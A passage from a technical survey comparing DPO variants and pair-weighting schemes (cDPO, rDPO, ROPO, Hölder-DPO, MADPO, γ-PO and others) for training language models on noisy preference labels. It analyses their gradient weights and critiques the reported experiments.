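The last column is the most useful for comparing losses, because a different learning rate can compensate for the overall size of the weights. DPO is fairly moderate, since a pair's weight can at most double. The exponential loss has no upper limit, so a few mislabelled pairs could dominate a batch. The hinge loss gives pairs with negative margins no extra weight. (IPO's squared loss gives them a weight that grows in proportion to their distance from its target.)

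The Savage loss is the only one of the four that gives less weight to a pair whose margin is far below zero. A convex loss cannot do this because its slope, which sets the weight, stays the same or gets steeper as the margin falls. Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss among convex losses, but with β at 0.1 it is concave below a margin of about −7.

In the summarisation experiments, the losses reached similar peak win rates, and choosing a suitable β mattered more than choosing the loss. These runs used ordinary human comparisons, so they do not show how the losses compare when a large share of the labels is wrong.

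### Label smoothing limits the margin

*Conservative DPO* (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε. It adds a small term for the opposite label:

−(1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u)

This is a form of label smoothing, a standard technique for training classifiers. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) show that the pair weight becomes

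β( σ(−βΔ) − ε )

The weight reaches zero at Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε)/β, which is 22 nats when ε and β are both 0.1. Beyond that margin, the weight is negative and the pair lowers its own margin. Even if the model memorises a mislabelled pair, that pair cannot raise its own margin above 22 nats.

cDPO subtracts the same constant from every pair's weight, which slightly increases the weight of a pair that looks mislabelled relative to a pair with a margin of zero. A pair with a margin of −40 has 2.2 times the weight of a pair at zero under cDPO, compared with 2.0 times under DPO.

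Smoothing shrinks the ideal margin further. In the earlier example, wrong labels reduced it from 29.4 to 18.2 nats under DPO, and cDPO with the correct ε reduces it to 13.1 nats.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Chowdhury and colleagues propose *robust DPO* (rDPO), which subtracts the term for the opposite label instead of adding it:

( −(1 − ε) log σ(u) + ε log σ(−u) ) / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is the true error rate and the errors are random, the average of this loss over the noisy labels equals the DPO loss on the clean ones. The ideal margin in the example therefore returns to 29.4 nats. The pair weight is

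β( σ(−βΔ) + ε/(1 − 2ε) )

rDPO gives every pair a larger weight than DPO does, including the mislabelled ones. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO moves more strongly in the wrong direction on a mislabelled pair. It helps because it adds the same constant to every pair's weight and correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the average update moves further towards the correct preference.

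The correction relies on averaging over many related pairs. For a single pair, the weight never falls below βε/(1 − 2ε) and the loss has no lower limit, so rDPO restrains memorisation even less than DPO does. When ε is 0.4, the weight falls only from 2.5β at the start towards 2β, so almost none of DPO's saturation remains.

The method also needs a good estimate of ε. In the example, 86% of the noisy labels favour the same response. If a developer sets ε to 0.14 or more, the corrected loss implies that all raters agree, and the ideal margin becomes infinite. The true error rate there was 0.1, so a modest overestimate is enough to cause this. Even with the right ε, according to the theory of Chowdhury and colleagues, a noisy dataset must be about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as large as a clean one. That factor is 1.6 at an error rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

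One test of rDPO had GPT-2 Large complete film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The models were trained on 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels swapped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on the original labels also scored 0.99.

This is close to an ideal case for rDPO, since the error rate was known and every pair followed the same simple rule. Larger updates may also have helped. With ε at 0.4, rDPO's initial weights are five times DPO's, which under plain gradient descent is initially equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by five.

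On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true error rate is unknown, Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε for rDPO and chose 0.1. Training Llama 2 7B with rDPO raised its win rate by 51.2% relative to the SFT model's, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. They reused rDPO's ε for cDPO instead of tuning it separately, which favours rDPO.

### Giving less weight to pairs that look wrong

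Liang and colleagues combine a new loss with filtering. Their method, ROPO, adds a multiple of σ(−u) to the DPO loss. Writing A for the coefficient that sets how much of this term to add, the pair weight is

β · 4A/(1 + A)² · σ(−u) · ( 1 + Aσ(u) )

The main experiments use A = 14, which makes the weight peak at a margin just below zero and fall on both sides. For very negative margins, the weight levels off at a quarter of its maximum, so a pair that looks mislabelled still has some influence. The added term on its own has a weight proportional to σ(u)σ(−u), the same as in maximum preference optimisation.

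During training, ROPO repeatedly drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. The model writes new responses to the prompts from those pairs. ROPO pairs the new responses with the original ones, labels the originals as better, and adds the new pair with the lowest loss for each prompt. The table gives Mistral 7B's win rates, as judged by GPT-4, against an older OpenAI model on UltraFeedback and against the reference summaries on Reddit.

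| Method | UltraFeedback, no swaps | 20% swapped | 40% swapped | Reddit summaries, no swaps | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| cDPO | 76.3% | 63.6% | 58.9% | 59.4% | 56.6% | 49.4% |
| rDPO | 87.0% | 84.5% | 83.2% | 62.4% | 54.4% | 52.6% |
| ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% |

ROPO's performance fell only slightly as the labels became noisier, while cDPO did worse than DPO in every column. rDPO beat DPO only at 40% noise, and by a much smaller margin than in the film-review experiment.

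ROPO also beat DPO by 16 percentage points on Reddit summaries even when no labels had been swapped. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels contain many errors, but the new responses that ROPO adds could also explain it.

On UltraFeedback, the ROPO loss alone, without filtering or new responses, scored 89.2% with no labels swapped, 87.6% with 20% swapped and 86.3% with 40% swapped. It did better than DPO on the noisy labels but worse on the original ones, though that last comparison is less controlled because the DPO score comes from the published Zephyr model. Adding the filter raised the score with 40% swapped by another 1.7 points. At both noise levels, changing the loss made a larger difference than adding the filter, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of the method.

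*Hölder-DPO* reduces the weight much further. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, require that a mislabelled pair's influence on the trained model falls to zero as the pair looks more and more wrong. Statisticians call this the redescending property. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, cDPO and rDPO lack it. Their own loss is

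−(1 + γ)σ(u)^γ + γσ(u)^(1 + γ)

where γ is a positive setting, 2 by default. Differentiating this gives a pair weight of

βγ(1 + γ) · σ(u)^γ · σ(−u)²

When γ is 2, positive and negative margins of equal size get the same weight. The loss equals the Savage loss minus 1 when γ is 1.

Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to find wrong labels. They estimate the share of labels that are wrong, then flag that share of pairs, choosing those with the lowest σ(u). The table shows the effect of γ in a repeat of the film-review experiment with 40% of the labels swapped. Precision is the share of flagged pairs whose labels had been swapped.

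| γ | Average reward | Estimated share of wrong labels | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% |

The default setting is precise partly because it flags few pairs. The method finds about 55% of the swapped labels at γ = 2 and about 86% at γ = 6. Choosing the better value would require knowing the error rate in advance.

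In tests of larger models on Open Assistant conversations with 40% of the labels swapped, an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model had a win rate of 63.1% with Hölder-DPO, 58.0% with DPO and 57.4% with rDPO. The 12-billion-parameter NeMo model had win rates of 64.7%, 60.2% and 59.9%, respectively.

*FocalPO* adapts a loss from computer vision. The original focal loss multiplies a classifier's loss by a factor that emphasises examples the classifier gets wrong. FocalPO reverses this by multiplying the DPO loss by σ(u)^γ, which is close to 1 for pairs with large positive margins and close to 0 for pairs with large negative ones. Differentiating the product gives a pair weight of

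β · σ(u)^γ · σ(−u) · ( 1 + γ log σ(u) )

The last factor is negative when σ(u) is below e^(−1/γ). Training on the pair then moves the model away from the pair's label, because the scaled loss also approaches zero as σ(u) approaches zero. With β at 0.1, the factor is negative below a margin of −5 if γ is 1, but only below −100 if γ is 0.1.

The next table compares the weights under all these methods, with β at 0.1.

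| Method | Weight at Δ = −40 | Weight at Δ = 0 | Weight at Δ = +40 | Weight at −40 divided by weight at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.098 | 0.050 | 0.0018 | 2.0 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.088 | 0.040 | −0.0082 | 2.2 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.063 | 0.0143 | 1.8 |
| ROPO, A = 14 | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.0066 | 0.31 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.0002 | 0.038 | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| FocalPO, γ = 1 | −0.0053 | 0.0077 | 0.0017 | −0.7 |

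### Difficult pairs can look mislabelled

ROPO, Hölder-DPO and FocalPO all use a pair's margin to assess its label. A negative margin may mean that the label is wrong or that the pair is an exception to what the model has learned so far. Gao and colleagues removed the pairs with the highest held-out DPO loss because they considered them too difficult, and found that swapping the labels of such pairs did not help. ROPO removes the pairs with the highest training loss because they may be mislabelled. Both losses rise as the margin falls, so the two methods can remove the same pairs for different reasons.

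Liang and colleagues measured how often their filter mistakes an unchanged pair for one with swapped labels. Among the 20% of Reddit pairs with the highest ROPO loss, 60% had swapped labels and the other 40% had their original labels. Under DPO, only 34% of the top 20% had swapped labels. Since both losses rank pairs by margin, ROPO's advantage must come from how training with it separates the margins of swapped and unchanged pairs.

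A redescending loss makes it harder for a correct pair to recover once its margin is well below zero. DPO doubles such a pair's weight, while Hölder-DPO, which is redescending, cuts it to 0.5% of its starting value at a margin of −40. Under Hölder-DPO, the pair can then recover only if training on other pairs raises its margin.

These losses also treat genuine disagreement as error. When nine labels in ten favour one response and β is 0.1, the best margin is about 48 nats under ROPO, compared with 22 under DPO. Under Hölder-DPO with γ at 2, the two sides never balance, because each label keeps the same weight on either side and the majority always outweighs the minority. A larger margin is right if the tenth label is a mistake, but wrong if one person in ten really holds that preference. Liang and colleagues keep part of the DPO loss in ROPO partly because the softer preferences it produces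 may protect minority views.

Close preferences are the hardest to separate from errors. Liang and colleagues calculate that, if 30% of labels are wrong and 60% of people prefer the better response, the model's predicted probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their ideal values before the DPO loss reliably separates correct labels from swapped ones. The theory behind Hölder-DPO assumes that a well-trained model gives σ(u)^γ close to zero for mislabelled pairs. For a swapped 60–40 preference, σ(u) would be 0.4, so with γ = 2 the term would be 0.16 rather than close to zero.

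The film-review experiments make mislabelled pairs look easier to detect than they usually are. Both research groups discarded pairs whose true rewards differed by 0.1 or less, which removed many of the correct pairs that are easiest to mistake for errors. They also swapped labels at random, whereas human annotators probably make more mistakes on close comparisons.

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied their detector to Anthropic's original data and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. They inspected the flagged pairs and found many in which a model should refuse the prompt but both responses supplied the information. Neither response in such a pair is clearly better, so the label may be arbitrary rather than wrong.

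Removing the flagged pairs nevertheless improved every method they tested, and DPO on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. On this dataset, Hölder-DPO was more useful for finding pairs to discard than for training the final model. Qu and colleagues try to avoid a fixed rule by learning the weights during training, using both the sum and the difference of the two implicit rewards.

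## Does reweighting pairs on purpose improve the model?

Models trained with deliberately unequal weights usually score higher than models trained with ordinary DPO, but most reported gains are only a few percentage points. Few experiments rule out that a better choice of β would have produced the same gains. The weighting rules also conflict, since some strengthen the training signal from difficult pairs and others weaken it.

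### What can an added weight change?

Suppose that many people compare the same two responses and a share q of the labels favours the first one. Let u be β times the margin in favour of that response. We multiply the loss by w⁺ when the label favours the first response and by w⁻ when it favours the second. The average loss is then

−q · w⁺ · log σ(u) − (1 − q) · w⁻ · log σ(−u)

At the minimum, the two kinds of label push equally hard, so q · w⁺ · σ(−u) = (1 − q) · w⁻ · σ(u). Since σ(u)/σ(−u) = e^u, taking logarithms gives

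u = log( q/(1 − q) ) + log( w⁺/w⁻ )

Qu and colleagues derive this formula to show that weights can undo the effect of wrong labels. In the example from the previous section, random errors reduced the ideal margin from 29.4 to 18.2 nats. Giving the majority labels 3.1 times the weight of the minority labels would restore it.

If a weight does not depend on the label, w⁺ equals w⁻ and the second term is zero. A weight that depends only on the prompt, or on how close the two responses are, therefore cannot change what a fully flexible model would learn from unlimited data. Weighted preference optimisation (WPO, 2024) weights each pair by the probability of its responses under the current policy, so data from other models count more when they resemble the policy's own output. The same result holds for WPO as long as the weight treats both responses alike, because swapping the label then leaves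 the weight unchanged.

Such weights can still matter in real training, where models have limited capacity and must fit some pairs less well to fit others better. In the earlier example of a policy with one parameter, multiplying the loss on one kind of comparison by ten would make the best response the least likely, just as including ten times as many of those comparisons did. Weights also change how far each pair's margin moves before training stops. For an isolated pair, doubling the weight has the same effect as training twice as long. If the pair has a single label, and therefore an infinite ideal margin, the weight can affect only the speed of learning.

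### Learning the weights during training

Qu and colleagues set up two nested problems. The inner one trains the policy with given weights, and the outer one looks for the weights that give the trained policy the lowest DPO loss on clean labels. They prove that the solution recovers the ideal margins of clean data. The proof allows a separate weight for every pair and label, and it assumes that any pair in the noisy training set could also appear in the clean set. A developer with clean labels for all those pairs could train on them directly, so the theorem is better support for the form of the weights than for a prediction of practical results.

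Their practical method, PACMR-DPO, needs no clean labels. A small network reads the sum and the difference of a pair's two implicit rewards, and outputs two numbers, a and b. The pair's added weight is σ(au + b). To train this network, Qu and colleagues assume that a good policy should prefer the same response when the prompt is reworded. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy makes a trial update using the current weights.
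2. The updated policy chooses between the two responses to each prompt in a second batch, ignoring the labels. The method drops any choice with a confidence below 60%.
3. The policy compares the same responses again, using prompts that a translation system has put into Chinese and back into English. A consistency loss measures how well the policy repeats its choices.
4. The weight network gives more weight to training pairs whose gradients also point towards a lower consistency loss, and less weight to the others.

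The fourth step would normally need a separate gradient for every pair. The method avoids this by moving the LoRA parameters slightly forwards and backwards along the gradient of the consistency loss and measuring how much each pair's DPO loss changes.

Consistency is an indirect test of whether a preference is correct, because a policy that has learned a wrong preference can repeat it for both versions of a prompt. The consistency loss also falls when the policy becomes more confident in the responses it already prefers.

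In the experiments, Llama 2 7B trained for one pass on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data, with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels swapped. GPT-5.1 then compared each trained model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the same noisy data. The table gives wins minus losses in percentage points, calculated from the paper's scores. Dr. DPO is another loss designed for noisy data.

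| Method | Summaries, 20% swapped | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% swapped | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 32.9 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 25.3 | 32.5 | 22.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.4 | 51.8 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 44.0 | 23.6 |
| Fixed weight σ(u) | 44.3 | 53.0 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 20.0 |
| Weights learned from clean labels | 41.4 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 41.0 | 59.0 | 22.9 |
| PACMR-DPO | 47.6 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 44.9 | 60.8 | 24.0 |

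With 800 prompts, each figure has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so PACMR-DPO is clearly ahead of the fixed weight in only two of the six columns: summaries with 40% of labels swapped and dialogue with 30% swapped. The fixed weight multiplies DPO's relative weight σ(−u) by σ(u), which gives the same bell shape as maximum preference optimisation. Much of the improvement over DPO therefore came from a simple rule that gives less weight to pairs whose labels the policy contradicts.

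The learned weights separated swapped from unswapped labels in most settings. On summaries with 20% of labels swapped, the average weight was 0.72 for unswapped pairs and 0.33 for swapped ones. On dialogue with 40% swapped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, yet PACMR-DPO beat DPO by 24 points. A difference of 0.02 in average weight is unlikely to explain that gain. The weights may have varied usefully within each group, or the model may have benefited from updates about half the usual size. A run with a constant weight of 0.51 would test the second explanation.

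The method's performance also depends on its confidence threshold. On summaries with 20% of the labels swapped, its raw win rate was 54.6% with a threshold of 0.55, 61.6% with 0.60 and 50.9% with 0.70.

### Is a larger weight the same as a larger β?

Another way to treat pairs differently is to give each its own β. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *SP2DPO* that no fixed weight on the loss can reproduce this, because β also changes how quickly a pair saturates. The table compares an ordinary pair with one whose loss is tripled and one whose β is tripled.

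| Margin Δ | Pair weight, β = 0.1 | Loss × 3, β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.073 | 0.219 | 0.286 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| +10 | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.014 |
| +30 | 0.0047 | 0.014 | 0.000037 |

Tripling a pair's loss triples its weight at every margin, whereas tripling its β does so only at the start of training. Once the margin passes 6.9 nats, a pair with the larger β has less weight than an ordinary pair at the same margin. If three in four labels favour the same response, the ideal margin is 11 nats whether or not the loss is tripled, but 3.7 nats with the larger β.

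He et al. give a larger β to pairs whose preference is clear and important, and describe this as stronger enforcement. That description fits the early updates, but in a long training run those pairs would saturate at smaller margins than the pairs the researchers consider less informative.

To choose each β, they had three language models rate the 59,960 pairs in their version of UltraFeedback before training. Each model estimated the size of the difference between the two responses and its confidence that the label was right, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The pair's coefficient is

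β = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence

A difference of 0.8 with a confidence of 0.9 gives a β of 0.224. The models also sorted the differences into categories such as safety, factuality and style, but the formula does not use the category. A safety failure therefore gets a larger β than a difference in style only if the raters score it as larger or more certain.

The default schedule combines the three models' ratings under three different prompts. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates. The paper reports no random or default result for Mistral.

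| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81% | 38.96% | 13.68% | 30.65% |
| Random β for each pair | 6.02% | 39.35% | – | 32.02% |
| One β, best of three | 7.45% | 41.08% | 32.57% | 34.80% |
| Default schedule | 6.82% | 41.02% | – | 34.19% |
| Best schedule found | 7.55% | 42.15% | 31.23% | 34.19% |

A single well-chosen β did slightly better than the default schedule on all three models that allow the comparison. The best schedule beat the single β on two of four models, but He and colleagues chose that schedule from at least nine candidates by its score on the same benchmark. The single β had only three candidates (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5), all higher than many of the values the schedules could use.

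The default schedule beat random values of β by 0.8 to 2.2 points, so the ratings may carry useful information. But this comparison is not a clean test either, because the random values were drawn uniformly between 0.03 and 0.3, and their average and spread could differ from the schedule's.

### Weights from the policy's own margins

β-DPO, introduced in 2024, adjusts β while the model trains. As Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, summarises the method, it sets one coefficient for each batch:

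β_batch = β · ( 1 + m(Δ_avg − Δ_0) )

Δ_avg is the average margin in the batch, Δ_0 is a threshold, and m is a factor between 0 and 1. β-DPO gives batches with large margins a larger β, which is meant to prevent overfitting on easy pairs. It also samples pairs from each batch, favouring those with margins close to the threshold. This leaves out many of the easiest pairs and many whose labels strongly conflict with the policy.

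Rho objects that the formula can produce a negative β. With a base β of 0.1, m at 0.6 and a threshold of zero, an average margin of 5 gives a β of 0.4, but an average of −5 gives −0.2. The pair weights are then negative, so training pushes the margins further down. Rho also objects that easy and difficult pairs in the same batch have to share one β.

A more basic objection is that a large implicit-reward margin does not always mean a large difference in quality. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* after examining individual pairs. They also argue that β-DPO gives too little weight to pairs that confuse the model.

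Their own method, ε-DPO, considers whether a slightly different β would separate the pair better. Retraining the model for every pair would be impossible, so the method estimates the result from the raw scores that the policy and the reference model give each possible next token. For a slightly smaller β, it uses

(1 + ε) × policy score − ε × reference score

For a slightly larger β, it replaces ε with −ε. The pair gets the smaller β if the estimated log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows as β falls, gets the larger β if the gap grows as β rises, and otherwise keeps the same β. The average β over the batch then becomes the starting β for the next step.

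This test depends on the implicit margin more than the objection suggests. In the exact theory, dividing β by 1 + ε multiplies every margin by 1 + ε. The gap therefore grows whenever the margin is positive, so the test depends only on the margin's sign. The token-by-token estimate adds a correction, which for small ε means comparing the margin with the difference between the two responses' KL divergences, each summed over the response's tokens. Lee and colleagues found that pairs assigned a larger β had smaller margins on average than pairs assigned a smaller β, as we would expect from this calculation.

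ε-DPO therefore tends to raise β for difficult pairs, while β-DPO raises it for batches of easy ones. Both groups describe their choice as sensible because β has two effects. Lee and colleagues emphasise that a larger β scales up the gradient, and the case for β-DPO emphasises that it keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Which effect is stronger depends on the pair's margin, and with β at 0.1 they balance at 12.8 nats.

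On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% with ε-DPO, compared with 43.4% with β-DPO and 40.3% with DPO. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so differences in training or evaluation may have contributed to the gap.

### Weights from a separate reward model

Rho's method, margin-adaptive DPO (MADPO), takes the margin from a reward model trained on the same preference pairs. Let h be the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. MADPO multiplies the DPO loss by

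w(h) = σ( c·h ) / σ(h)

The factor c depends on the size of h. It is close to a maximum, c_max, for small reward gaps, equals 1 at a threshold τ, and falls towards a minimum, c_min, beyond that. If h is below −τ, the weight is 1, because the formula could otherwise give enormous weights to pairs that may be mislabelled.

Rho describes MADPO as amplifying difficult pairs, but the weight depends strongly on the label. With c_max at 4, c_min at 0.25 and τ at 7, a pair with h = 1 has a weight of 1.34. If the label goes against the reward model, so that h = −1, the weight is 0.07. When the reward model's probabilities are accurate, the average weight over both labels is exactly 1:

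σ(h) · σ(c·h)/σ(h) + σ(−h) · σ(−c·h)/σ(−h) = σ(c·h) + σ(−c·h) = 1

MADPO therefore moves weight from labels that contradict the reward model's ranking to labels that match it, rather than giving close comparisons more total weight. This multiplies the ideal value of βΔ by c, according to the formula at the start of this section.

The reduction for easy pairs is much weaker than the description implies. At h = 10, the weight is 0.95 when the label agrees with the reward model and 1 when it does not. The ideal βΔ falls only from 10 to 9.95, even though c is about 0.3. Rho proves that a smaller c gives a smaller ideal margin, but the change is tiny for pairs like this one.

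The experiment trained Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, which ranged from −3 to 3. In the high-quality data, the model wrote both responses in every pair. In the medium-quality data, half the pairs contained a real negative review instead, and in the low-quality data all of them did. The table gives the average reward on 2,000 prompts.

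| Method | High quality | Medium quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.48 |
| IPO | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| β-DPO | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.76 |
| MADPO | 2.23 | 2.23 | 1.95 |

These gains are large, but a smaller β might have produced many of them. Rho kept β at 0.1 for every method, but tried five configurations of β-DPO and six of MADPO and reported the best for each dataset. With c_max at 2, MADPO kept improving on the medium- and low-quality data as the threshold rose to 10. True reward gaps in this experiment cannot exceed 6, and at a threshold of 10, c is between 1.94 and 2 for all of them. The ideal margin is then about twice DPO's for nearly every pair, and ordinary DPO has the same ideal margin when β is 0.05.

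The ablation fits this explanation. A version that only amplified small reward gaps performed best or nearly best in every setting, while a version that only dampened large gaps gave smaller gains over DPO. A DPO run with β at 0.05 or 0.025 would show how much the reward model adds.

### Higher targets for easy pairs

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, take the opposite view of close comparisons. They consider pairs with small reward gaps ambiguous and likely to be noisy, so their method, γ-PO, reduces the influence of those pairs. It subtracts a target γ_i from the difference between the two implicit rewards, giving each pair a relative weight of

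σ( γ_i − u )

γ-PO chooses new targets for every batch. Lowering a target always lowers the loss, and does so most for pairs with small gaps, so these pairs get the lowest targets. A penalty keeps the targets close to uniform. Easy pairs still have less weight than difficult ones, because their larger u outweighs their higher target, but the difference is smaller than it would be with a fixed target.

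Sun and colleagues sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model they were about to train. They paired the response that a reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest, then compared several modified losses on the same data. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
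| DPO | 46.8% | 22.5% | 67.8% | 32.3% |
| rDPO | 47.8% | 23.7% | 68.2% | 34.1% |
| β-DPO | 48.2% | 23.3% | 68.0% | 32.4% |
| γ-DPO | 47.8% | 23.8% | 70.6% | 34.4% |

β-DPO, rDPO and γ-DPO change the weights in different ways, and all three beat DPO, mostly by less than 2 points. The gains were much larger for Qwen on Arena-Hard, where DPO won 54.3% of comparisons, β-DPO 61.0%, rDPO 65.2% and γ-DPO 68.4%. Because such different rules all helped, the gains may have a shared cause, such as poorly chosen settings for the DPO run.

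γ-PO also improved SimPO on all four models, raising the length-controlled win rate by 1.1 points for Llama and Gemma, 1.9 for Mistral and 5.7 for Qwen. The Mistral result is hard to attribute to the weights. The plotted targets for that model range only from about 0.23 to 0.28, and a change of 0.05 in the target changes a pair's relative weight by at most 0.0125. Differences between training runs could account for some of this gain.

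With 20% of the labels swapped, Mistral's average score over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard was 23.1% with SimPO alone, 24.7% with SimPO and γ-PO, and 24.4% with SimPO and β-DPO's rule.

### Weights from a verifier

In mathematics, a program can assess a rejected answer directly. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, built a verifier that scores worked solutions for six kinds of error, including contradictions between steps, missing steps and a wrong final answer. A weighted sum of these scores gives the solution's wrongness. The weight before rescaling is

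wrongness + (1 − c) + perplexity/100

Here c measures the model's confidence in its final answer. Lu and colleagues calculate it by applying the sigmoid to the answer's log-probability. Because a log-probability is never positive, c cannot exceed 0.5, even when the model is certain. The confidence term therefore varies only between 0.5 and 1, while the perplexity term varies between 0.05 and 1.5 over the typical range they give. A solution with unusual wording can get a larger weight than one with a serious error.

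A pipeline that weights preference pairs reportedly improves a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model more than unweighted DPO does. But its verifier also selects the rejected solutions, choosing ones that look convincing but contain errors. Isolating the effect of the weights would require training on the same pairs with equal weights.

### Would a better β do as well?

| Method | Source of the signal | Effect on difficult pairs | Effect on easy pairs |
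|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Policy's margins, averaged over the batch | Smaller β | Larger β |
| ε-DPO | Estimated effect of changing β | Usually larger β | Usually smaller β |
| MADPO | Reward model | Shifts weight to labels the reward model supports | Almost none |
| γ-PO | Policy's reward gap | Lower target, less weight | Higher target, more weight |
| SP²DPO | Ratings by language models | Smaller β | Larger β |

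In the first four rows, difficulty means a small or negative margin or reward gap, and in the last row it means a small or uncertain difference in quality. Selective DPO discards difficult pairs, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero.

Raising the weight of close comparisons may help when their labels are accurate, and lowering it may help when the labels are noisy, so the opposite rules could all be right for different data. The experiments do not establish this, because they also differ in models, data and tuning. Comparison with an untuned baseline could easily produce gains of the reported size. In Kruzhilov's experiments, two ordinary DPO settings with almost the same validation loss differed by 14 points on AlpacaEval 2.

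Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence that a gain over DPO can remain after β is tuned. They trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's data with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and the best ε-DPO model beat the best DPO model. But ε-DPO also changes the shared β from step to step. Running DPO with that same β schedule for every pair would show whether treating pairs differently was necessary.

A stricter test of any weighting rule would shuffle the weights among the pairs, which preserves their average and spread but removes their connection to the data. If the shuffled weights work as well as the original ones, the signal behind the weights is not responsible for the gain. For rules that recalculate the weights during training, they would have to be shuffled within each batch.

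Unequal weights also make the average gradient noisier. If half the pairs have a weight of 1.9 and the other half 0.1, and the pairs' gradients vary independently and by similar amounts, the average is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 55% of the pairs. Shuffled weights add the same noise but no longer carry information about individual pairs, so a rule could do better than its shuffled version and still do worse than equal weights. The experiment therefore also needs an unweighted run with its own tuned β, learning rate and stopping point.
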